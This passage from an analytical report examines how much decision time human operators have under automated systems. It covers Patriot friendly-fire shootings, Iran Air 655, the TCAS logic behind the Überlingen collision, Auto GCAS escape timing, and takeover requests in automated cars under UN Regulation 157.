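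Waiting was also risky. If the missile had been real, the crew would have been its target, and every second of delay would have left less time to intercept it. But the crew's training discouraged waiting even when there was still time. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. Such training can stop operators from considering an option as effectively as leaving it off their screens.

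### How long the Tornado's attackers had

Published accounts disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Ministry says about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. Mary Cummings, who ran the missile-redirecting experiments, has written that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. ARI's 2026 policy paper, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, cites the Tornado in arguing for a five-second minimum for human decisions. It says that less than ten seconds passed between the target's detection and the missile's impact.

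The Ministry's figure of one minute is the time the crew had to decide, while Cummings's ten seconds is the length of a veto period, which exists only in automatic mode. Her figure can therefore apply to the Tornado only if the battery was in that mode.

Hawley gives his figure in a sentence about how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. He does not specify whether the figure is the time the crew had to fire or the time it took. If it is the latter, he and the Ministry could both be right, because a crew trained to engage early may have fired within ten seconds when it could have waited a minute. That would fit the finding about delay, but neither document confirms it.

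ARI cites no source for its version. It resembles Hawley's figure, except that the ten seconds also cover detection and the interceptor's flight, which is hard to believe. The Tornado was at 17,938 feet, or about 5.5 kilometres. An interceptor averaging one kilometre per second would have taken at least 5.5 seconds to reach it, leaving less than five seconds for the radar to detect the aircraft, the computer to classify it, and the crew to check its identity and fire.

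The Ministry's figure of one minute is the best-supported one for the Tornado. The board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with the US investigators. Hawley's team had read the classified inquiry reports, so his figure deserves some weight, but he mentions it only in passing. ARI concludes that the operator "functioned as a witness", but a crew that could have waited most of a minute had more influence than that.

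It is less clear which mode the battery was in, because the Ministry does not name one. It writes that the crew "launched the missile" and considers what would have happened if the crew had delayed, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Bode and Watts also quote an account in which the person who "made the call" was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. But Hawley blames both shootings on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and writes that a change of procedure after the Tornado shooting allowed Patriot to "remain" in it. That is evidence of how units generally operated, but it doesn't establish which mode this battery was in. A person most likely fired the missile, though no published account establishes this. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew would have had to halt the engagement to delay the launch.

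### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before it fired again. Units therefore put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still classify tracks and choose targets, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this changed the default from firing to not firing.

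On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In Hawley's account, the shooting then unfolded as follows:

1. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was none, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
2. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a possible engagement.
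3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot in the heat of the moment.
4. The first launcher to become available fired automatically.
5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where the missile should have been, and found White's aircraft.

With the launchers on standby, the order to make them ready was the last human step before firing. The tactical director thought the order would give him time to decide, but by giving it he also consented to firing. After that, he could only try to abort the missile in flight.

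Hawley sees this as a symptom of a wider fault in the automatic mode, which he describes as mostly all-or-none. It has few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the computer's logic during an engagement, such as a step at which someone has to confirm that a track really is a missile. Without such steps, operators can only let the whole process run or stop it. Commanders improvised a leverage point by holding the launchers on standby, but this gave them no separate control over a doubtful track. An officer could not make a launcher ready and still keep the decision about that track open.

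In other accounts, humans played a more deliberate role. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an Iraqi missile and the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile", so it ordered the targeted battery "to launch status". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, which says that the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

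All three accounts may refer to the same order and disagree only about what the officer meant by it. Hawley is well placed to know, because he studied the shootings for the Army from 2004, interviewing people and reading the inquiry reports, but he published this account nearly 14 years after the event. The officer approved the launch by accident if Hawley is right, and without checking if the other accounts are right. In both versions, one short order was the only step between a false track and a launch.

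### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Whether a crew should believe an alarm depends partly on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Brookings, the board reported nine ballistic-missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter and 41,000 coalition flights in the first 30 days of combat, which it described as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friend to enemy.

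With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that Patriot recognises all nine missiles but also mistakes a fraction *f* of the flights for missiles. Then:

share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

If Patriot misclassifies one flight in 1,000, it raises 41 false alarms, and only 18 per cent of all alarms are real. If it misclassifies one in 10,000, about 69 per cent are real. An alarm is more likely to be real than false only if Patriot misclassifies fewer than about one flight in 4,600.

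These error rates are invented, and the calculation is rough. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft. US units fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 82 per cent of the known engagements were against real missiles, which is better than the calculation suggests. But this figure leaves out false alarms on which nobody fired. On 25 March, for example, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot was warned that a radar was targeting him and attacked it. Bode and Watts also quote a reporter who travelled with Patriot units and described screens that showed missiles where none existed. The share of all alarms that were real was therefore below 82 per cent, though nobody has published how far below.

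The relevant number for the Tornado is how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq fired, which the count of nine ballistic missiles does not show. But the 11 targets were nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so US Patriot units shot down no real anti-radiation missiles during the war.

The Army had sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. Under such attacks, most alarms might have been real, and a fast automatic response would have made sense. Instead, the coalition soon controlled the air and filled it with its own aircraft. Each alarm was then less likely to be real, even if the computer was as accurate as before. A crew might still be right to fire at fairly low odds, because a missile that gets through can kill many people. But the lower the odds, the more a crew gains from checking for as long as the decision window allows.

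### Operator error or bad design and training

The Army board that investigated the F/A-18 shooting recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. In its view, he had the authority and enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch and prevent the death, but failed to act. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and accuses the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

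Yet much of the evidence against blaming the crews comes from the Army's own inquiry. Hawley reports that it criticised Patriot training for drilling routines instead of teaching judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. His own team found that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassified some tracks, but this information did not reach training or procedures. In what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", designers had automated one function after another and left the rest to the operators without establishing whether people could do it.

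The operators were left with the difficult job of staying alert through long stretches in which nothing happened, then working out within moments what was going on and whether the computer was wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the model, this means a long orientation time, because a crew that has to rebuild its picture of the sky from scratch may need most of a one-minute window to do so.

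The same kinds of errors recurred in 2006, when the Army tested new Patriot software with a different unit. Hawley's team again saw simulated friendly-fire shootings far too often. Personal carelessness is not a good explanation for mistakes that different people keep making. The test cannot separate bad design from bad training, though, because the Army had trained this unit poorly too. Hawley also has a stake in the matter, because he had warned the Army in 1992 that it relied too much on automatic mode. But he gave that warning 11 years before the shootings, which is evidence that the problem was foreseeable, and the Army's investigators later told him that his paper had predicted what happened.

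There is little reason to blame the crew that shot down the Tornado, since it followed its rules and training. The case against the tactical director is stronger, because he gave the order and could still have stopped the missile in flight. Its strength depends on how many seconds he had to do so, which the published accounts don't give. However long he had, a reprimand would have held one officer responsible for a combination of settings that his superiors had introduced as a safeguard.

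### Iran Air 655 and human control in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a computerised system that tracks and engages targets. In Bode and Watts's account, the airliner appeared on the radar at 10.47 and the captain decided to fire at 10.51. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his crew told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

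The airliner was climbing, and Aegis displayed this correctly. But the system had automatically given it a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, which may explain why the crew reported a descent. The officer who should have checked the altitude didn't do so. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had believed a computer that was wrong, the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked a correct reading. The captain also had about four times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado, but the extra time didn't help because nobody used it to check whether the airliner was descending.

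The nearby frigate *Sides* received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. He may have found it easier to stay calm because the aircraft appeared to be heading for the *Vincennes*. His specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the *Vincennes* fired, so here too a short delay might have prevented the shooting.

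Bode and Watts, who study international relations, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined four sets of accidental shootings, including those by Patriot and the *Vincennes*. They conclude that human control over individual targeting decisions has become "meaningless" in some situations. Operators are supposed to step in when the system fails, but they have too little time, don't fully understand how it produces its results and lack a clear picture of the situation. Bode and Watts fear that everyday use will lead states to accept this as normal while diplomats are still debating what meaningful human control should require.

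Their best evidence about decision time is from January 2020, when an Iranian air-defence operator mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile. According to Iranian officials, he had about ten seconds to decide, and he tried to ask his superiors for permission but could not reach them. He fired, and all 176 people on board died.

Bode and Watts report that defenders of air-defence systems see these weapons as under control because they are strictly limited: they engage only certain kinds of targets in defined areas, and a human can override them. Hawley, a critic of Patriot, adds that operators could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles if they had to approve every shot. Such an attack is a case of inherent time scarcity, and requiring approval for each shot could leave the defended troops or city unprotected.

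The evidence supports Bode and Watts's conclusion, which they limit to particular situations. Because they selected cases that ended in disaster, they cannot show how often operators notice an error and hold fire, as the captain of the *Sides* did. Their claim that control at the moment of use is the decisive element is harder to reconcile with the Tornado shooting. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, a form of prior control, would probably have saved the aircraft without any action by the Patriot crew.

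### What changed in Patriot

The US Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, first responded to the F/A-18 shooting by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed its specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of combat. No more ballistic missiles arrived that Patriot might have had to intercept. The restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

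The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before Patriot engages a track. This provides the second look that commanders wanted in 2003, without turning an order to prepare into an order to fire. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions in the chain of command. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every type of transponder failure.

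Training changed less. Crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classification, but by 2017 the Army had not made the courses substantially longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors kept occurring in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

According to Brookings, about 17 years after the shootings the Army's air-defence manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews could use either manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically used automatic, according to the manual. The rule protects a friendly jet only if Patriot classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where there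 was only the F/A-18.

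## Collision avoidance in aircraft

Airliners and fighter jets carry safety systems with deadlines about as short as a Patriot crew's. When another aircraft comes too close, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives airline pilots a single command to climb or descend. The pilots must act at once, up to half a minute before a collision would occur, and they usually carry out the command by hand. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter jet's controls to keep it from hitting the ground, but leaves the decision to the pilot until the last moment at which the jet can still escape. Neither system uses machine learning.

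### How TCAS divides the last 48 seconds

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From the replies it calculates how far away each one is, how fast it is approaching and whether it is climbing or descending. Every second, it works out how long remains until the two aircraft are closest to each other. If they are going to pass too close, it alerts the pilots in two steps, at times that depend on altitude. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2012), gives these ranges:

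1. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest point, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". This *traffic advisory* prompts them to look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre yet.
2. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest point, they hear a command such as "climb, climb". This *resolution advisory* also appears on a cockpit display, which shows how fast to climb or descend.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

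At cruising altitude, pilots have about 13 seconds between the two alerts to find out what is going on. The second alert then commands a single action, which they are not supposed to evaluate. In terms of the model, TCAS moves the orientation time ahead of the deadline and removes nearly all the evaluation time.

Pilots should start to respond to a first resolution advisory within five seconds. If the command changes, they have 2.5 seconds, which is the delay TCAS assumes according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*. The time is presumably shorter because the pilot already has a hand on the controls. TCAS assumes a gentle manoeuvre at first, with an acceleration of 0.25 g. This rises to 0.35 g if TCAS reverses the direction or commands a faster climb or descent.

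The usual TCAS command is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. By a rough calculation, a pilot in level flight who gets the command 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest and responds after five seconds will have moved about 710 feet up or down by that point. One who responds after 15 seconds will have moved about 460 feet. TCAS aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, so a pilot who spends ten more seconds checking the command may use up much of the safety margin.

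### How well pilots comply

Pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS is designed for, which reduces its safety benefit, according to the *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* from SESAR, the European air-traffic research programme. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant to climb or descend more slowly, and climbed or descended faster instead. Pilots had to read the direction of the change from the display, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely. The current version replaces this command with "level off, level off".

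EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, used a year of radar recordings from core European airspace to check whether pilots complied with resolution advisories. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* covers 1,176 advisories, all of which lasted more than eight seconds so that pilots had a chance to respond. EUROCONTROL judged the responses by two standards, one of which was more lenient towards pilots who had to change their vertical speed a lot.

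The choice of standard can change the measured compliance rate considerably. Suppose a pilot descending at 1,500 feet per minute is told to climb at the same rate. If he does exactly what TCAS assumes, he takes five seconds to respond and about six more to reach the required rate. A check after eight seconds would count him as non-compliant. Any report of a compliance percentage should therefore state the standard used.

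SESAR proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot, which Airbus has already done on some aircraft. The aircraft then flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot intervenes, so the pilot's role changes from approving the manoeuvre to vetoing it. This also removes the pilot's response delay of up to five seconds. Designers could use the time saved to increase the distance between the aircraft or to issue commands later, when fewer would be unnecessary.

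### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths over southern Germany. Both had working TCAS. They collided near Überlingen, and everyone on both aircraft died.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air-accident investigators, describes a control centre in Zurich with one controller at work while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alarm and the direct telephone lines. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport, from a second screen and on a different radio frequency. The last minutes went as follows:

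| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alarm goes off in the Karlsruhe control centre, whose staff then try 11 times to phone Zurich |
| 103 | Last moment for the Zurich controller to restore the prescribed separation with a normal descent |
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
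| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller was a minute too late for an orderly solution. The BFU estimates that the visual alarm would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. That would have given him about 47 seconds to notice the problem and issue the instruction in time.

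The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, had enough time to follow either of the two commands it received. But the commands contradicted each other, and the crew lacked the information to compare them. The controller could see both aircraft on radar, but he told the crew that the Boeing was to its right when it was to its left. The crew also could not hear that TCAS had just told the Boeing to descend.

The order in which the commands arrived probably determined which one the crew followed. The controller told them to descend seven seconds before the first TCAS command, and the pilot was already pushing the nose down when he heard "climb, climb". BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not given his instruction first. This fits the laboratory finding that people with little time stay close to the first answer. When a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed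 out that the TCAS command was to climb, the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The rules did not settle the conflict either. International procedures at the time left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve it. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. A crew can hardly reconcile these instructions in 36 seconds.

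### Why TCAS did not change its commands

TCAS could already reverse its commands in 2002. It could have told the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev kept descending, but only under four conditions:

- at least nine seconds had passed since the first command;
- at least four seconds remained before the predicted collision;
- the aircraft already had more than 100 feet of vertical distance in the new direction;
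- the new direction promised a larger gap than the old one, and one of more than 100 feet.

The two time limits allowed a reversal during a 23-second window. But the aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height, and the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, found that the conditions for a reversal were not met. When the Boeing's crew correctly obeyed the command to descend faster, the gap between the aircraft shrank.

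The designers set these conditions because frequent reversals would destroy pilots' trust in the system, and a very late reversal achieves little. With four seconds left, a pilot who takes 2.5 seconds to respond has 1.5 seconds to manoeuvre. Accelerating at 0.35 g for that long moves the aircraft only about four metres from its previous path.

Still, engineers had developed better logic before the accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with this modification, TCAS reversed its commands, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a further revision, proposed in 2004, addressed cases in which one aircraft does not follow its command. The current version of TCAS includes improved reversal logic.

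### The rule that followed

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey a TCAS command, whether a contrary instruction from the ground came before, during or after it, unless complying was too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the worldwide rules, gave TCAS precedence in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The airline association IATA now tells pilots in its guidance to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

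The rule limits the pilot's discretion. BFU accepts in principle that the pilot should have the final say, but argues that in this situation the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The crews could not have avoided each other by sight at night and at a closing speed of about 365 metres per second. TCAS also relies on the two crews moving in opposite directions, so a pilot who departs from the command, even for sensible reasons, may put both aircraft on the same path.

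This is prior control, because people with months to think decided which source a crew should obey, so that the crew would not have to work it out in half a minute. It still depends on everyone knowing the rule and on the controller finding out what TCAS has commanded. In 2002, controllers were already supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the command, partly because the copilot was out of his seat and the radio frequency was busy. BFU therefore also recommended that aircraft transmit TCAS commands to controllers automatically.

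The European Union (2025) now accepts a successor, ACAS Xa, alongside the current version of TCAS in large turbine-powered aeroplanes. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a set of rules and thresholds. For ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xa, they specified how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assigned a penalty to each undesirable outcome, such as a collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversal. A computer calculated in advance which command has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the answers in a table. The pilot still gets one vertical command and very little time to question it.

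### The last safe moment

Auto GCAS works on a problem that kills many fighter pilots, which is flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, so the system has to be able to fly the escape itself. It repeats the following steps continuously:

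1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, speed and attitude.
2. It simulates the escape manoeuvre as if it began now. On the F-16, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.
3. It compares the simulated path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the escape would clear the buffer comfortably, it leaves the controls alone. It takes over when the escape would only just clear it.

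The height lost in the pull-up largely determines when that moment comes. For an aircraft at speed *v*, diving at angle *γ* and pulling *n* g, a rough formula is:

height lost = *v*² / ((*n* − 1) × *g*) × (1 − cos *γ*)

Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second towards flat ground, losing 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up uses about 137 metres of height. If the aircraft needs one second to roll level and the buffer is 50 metres, the escape must begin at about 287 metres. From 1,500 metres, the pilot has 12.1 seconds before the system takes over. With a gentler 3 g pull-up, the system would have to begin at about 423 metres, and the pilot would have 10.8 seconds, about 1.3 seconds less.

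This is why designers want the escape to be abrupt. They call an unnecessary or premature takeover a nuisance, and the usual criterion for avoiding one is that the manoeuvre should be "timely and aggressive". Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, state it in two parts. At least one control must be at its permitted limit until the aircraft is closest to the ground, and at that point:

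aircraft's height − terrain height = buffer

If the aircraft passes higher than that, the system has acted too early. If it passes lower, the system has acted too late.

### Several ways out instead of one

A system that tests several escape manoeuvres can wait until the last of them is about to become impossible. Suppose that a jet flies at 200 metres per second towards a ridge 3,000 metres ahead. These invented distances include the safety buffer:

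| Escape manoeuvre | Distance needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Climb straight ahead | 1,400 m | after 8 seconds |
| Climb and turn left | 1,200 m | after 9 seconds |
| Climb and turn right | 800 m | after 11 seconds |

If the system tests only the straight climb, it must take over after 8 seconds. If it tests all three maneuvers, it can wait until the straight climb and the left turn would no longer work and take over after 11 seconds, which gives the pilot three more seconds to decide.

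A person needs more time to choose from a longer list of options, but a computer can simulate another path in a fraction of a second, so here a longer list gives the pilot more time. The extra time helps only if the pilot knows which way is still open. In the last two of the 11 seconds, he can save himself only by turning right, so those seconds don't help him if he thinks only of pulling up.

Waiting also has risks. After 9 seconds the aircraft depends on one escape route, so the map must be accurate to its right as well as ahead of it. A computer that picks among several manoeuvres is also harder for the pilot to anticipate. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists an understandable response among the design principles that make Auto GCAS safe, and gives the F-16's simple roll and pull-up as an example.

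### Priorities and record

Hobbs and Li list the priorities of Auto GCAS in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it depends on not interfering too often, because pilots can switch the system off. In one study, a pilot expected most pilots to do so if it made a single mistake.

The requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) follow from this order. Auto GCAS must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a manoeuvre, start one manually, turn the system off and choose the level of protection.

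The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in autumn 2014, and by 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to Hobbs and Li. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that one of them was a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, while the jet in the dive above would hit the ground after 15 seconds.

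These counts come largely from the organisations that developed or operate the system. They are convincing when the pilot was unconscious, but a little less certain when he was conscious, because the buffer leaves some room and he might have pulled up just after the system did. They also don't include aircraft that crashed with the system on board. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground, and attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

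The F-35 got Auto GCAS in 2019, and the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it on the F-16, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system that also prevents midair collisions between fighters.

### Has the overridden pilot lost control?

In a narrow sense, a pilot whose aircraft suddenly rolls and pulls up by itself has lost control of it. He can interrupt the manoeuvre, but he has no time to judge whether he should, so at that moment his veto gives him as little real control as a Patriot operator's.

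Until the system took over, the pilot kept control and could order any manoeuvre, including several that the computer would never have chosen. The moment of takeover depends on the aircraft's speed, the terrain and the limits of the airframe, so the shortage of time is inherent in the situation. If the pilot had kept the controls a second longer, it would probably have been too late for any decision to make a difference. The grid operator's veto timer, by contrast, ended her choice 15 minutes before the power line required a decision.

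This defence depends on how accurately the system estimates the last moment. If the map is wrong or the buffer is too large, Auto GCAS takes away options the pilot still had. The defence also holds only if the pilot wants to clear the ground by at least the buffer, which may not be true when he deliberately flies very low. Letting him choose the level of protection in advance partly answers this objection, because he can decide how much margin he wants while he still has time to think.

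Auto GCAS can wait so long because engineers know the physics of the aircraft well and the ground does not move. Almost every pilot agrees with its objective of avoiding the ground, and pulling up is usually safe even when unnecessary. TCAS has a harder problem because its prediction also depends on what another crew will do, and this is where it failed at Überlingen. Patriot's problem was harder still, because its computer had to infer what an object was, and firing at a friendly aircraft is not a safe fallback.

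### Newer logic and learned controllers

Most designs for Auto GCAS simulate the escape repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing, so many use a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a moving point. Altunkaya and Özkol replace the simulation with a *control barrier function*, a quantity that stays at zero or above as long as the aircraft is safe. At each instant, their program checks whether the pilot's command would let this quantity approach zero too quickly, and changes the command if it would. How late and how strongly the program intervenes depends on the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed, and on settings that the researchers optimised beforehand.

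In simulations with a detailed F-16 model, the program avoided the ground in 849 of 850 dives from random starting conditions, without nuisance activations. This is promising, but no pilot took part in these tests, so they cannot show how pilots would react to a computer that alters their commands.

The same arrangement, which Hobbs and Li call *run-time assurance*, can supervise a controller trained by machine learning to fly. One controller flies the aircraft, and its inner workings may be opaque. A simpler program, which engineers can inspect fully, monitors that controller's commands and changes them when they would break a safety limit. In an F-16 with Auto GCAS, the opaque controller is the human pilot, but it could equally be a neural network. For example, researchers have trained a neural network to reproduce, in compressed form, the large table behind ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS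 X for drones.

Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely way to certify such controllers in the near term, since nobody can yet prove enough about how a neural network will behave. With run-time assurance, a human supervisor would also not have to catch a learned controller's errors within seconds. But it protects only against dangers that engineers can define as a limit and that the aircraft can escape by a known manoeuvre, so it can keep a learned controller from hitting a mountain far more easily than it can keep one from attacking the wrong aircraft.

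## Automated cars that hand control back

Auto GCAS takes control from a pilot who is about to run out of time, whereas many automated cars hand control back to the driver. The car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, and then issues a *takeover request*, a signal for the driver to take over. Automated cars generally use machine learning to recognise vehicles and people, but engineers often set fixed thresholds for when to warn the driver.

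SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and step in without being prompted. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. A level 2 driver may therefore get no request, and has to notice for herself that she has a decision to make.

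### What the car does if nobody answers

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second, and detects that the lane markings end in 500 metres. If it can only hand control back, the driver has just under 14 seconds to take over before nobody is steering. If it can also stop in its lane by itself, braking at a gentle 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 163 metres to stop. It can then wait a little over 9 seconds for the driver to respond before it brakes, and she can still take over during the 9 seconds it needs to stop. This gives her about 18 seconds to decide, and if she never responds, the car stops before the markings end.

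The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) built its rule for level 3 cars around such a fallback. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and added lane changes, as GlobalAutoRegs also records. When the car reaches its limits, the rule prescribes these steps:

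1. The car issues a *transition demand*, the regulation's term for a takeover request. Any on-board display that the driver was using for something else switches off at once, as UNECE explains in introducing the rule. After four seconds at the latest, the warning has to become more insistent.
2. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which usually means slowing down until it stops. It has to wait at least 10 seconds after the start of the demand before doing so, and the driver can still take over while it slows down.

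There are two exceptions. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

If the car can predict where it will reach its limit, such as the end of a motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 524 metres during the 10 seconds of waiting and the gentle stop. A map can give that much notice, but sensors often cannot. For example, the long-range radar on a 2018 Uber test car reached 180 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in five seconds. A car that first detects a broken-down lorry at that range cannot give its driver 10 seconds, so it has to brake by itself. The people who wrote the rule and the software decided this in advance, which is a form of prior control.

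Stopping is a much better default than driving on with nobody in control, but a stationary car on a motorway may be hit from behind. A car that can change lanes may be able to reach the hard shoulder before it stops.

The 10 seconds do not apply to cars that steer themselves but need constant supervision. UNECE treats this kind of driver assistance as level 2, and a separate UN regulation covers it. In Great Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes a car under Regulation 157 as performing the driving task instead of the driver. If a car offers both modes, its driver has to know which one is on. A driver who wrongly believes the car is in level 3 mode may wait for a request to take over that never comes, much as the Patriot officer in 2003 thought he had another step before firing.

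### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. It defined *takeover time* as the time from the request to take over, or from the event that required action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

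Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. The model of the decision window treats the time needed as fixed, but the time people take depends partly on the deadline. A fast response in an emergency therefore does not show that the driver had enough time.

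Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a fixed screen | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
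| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

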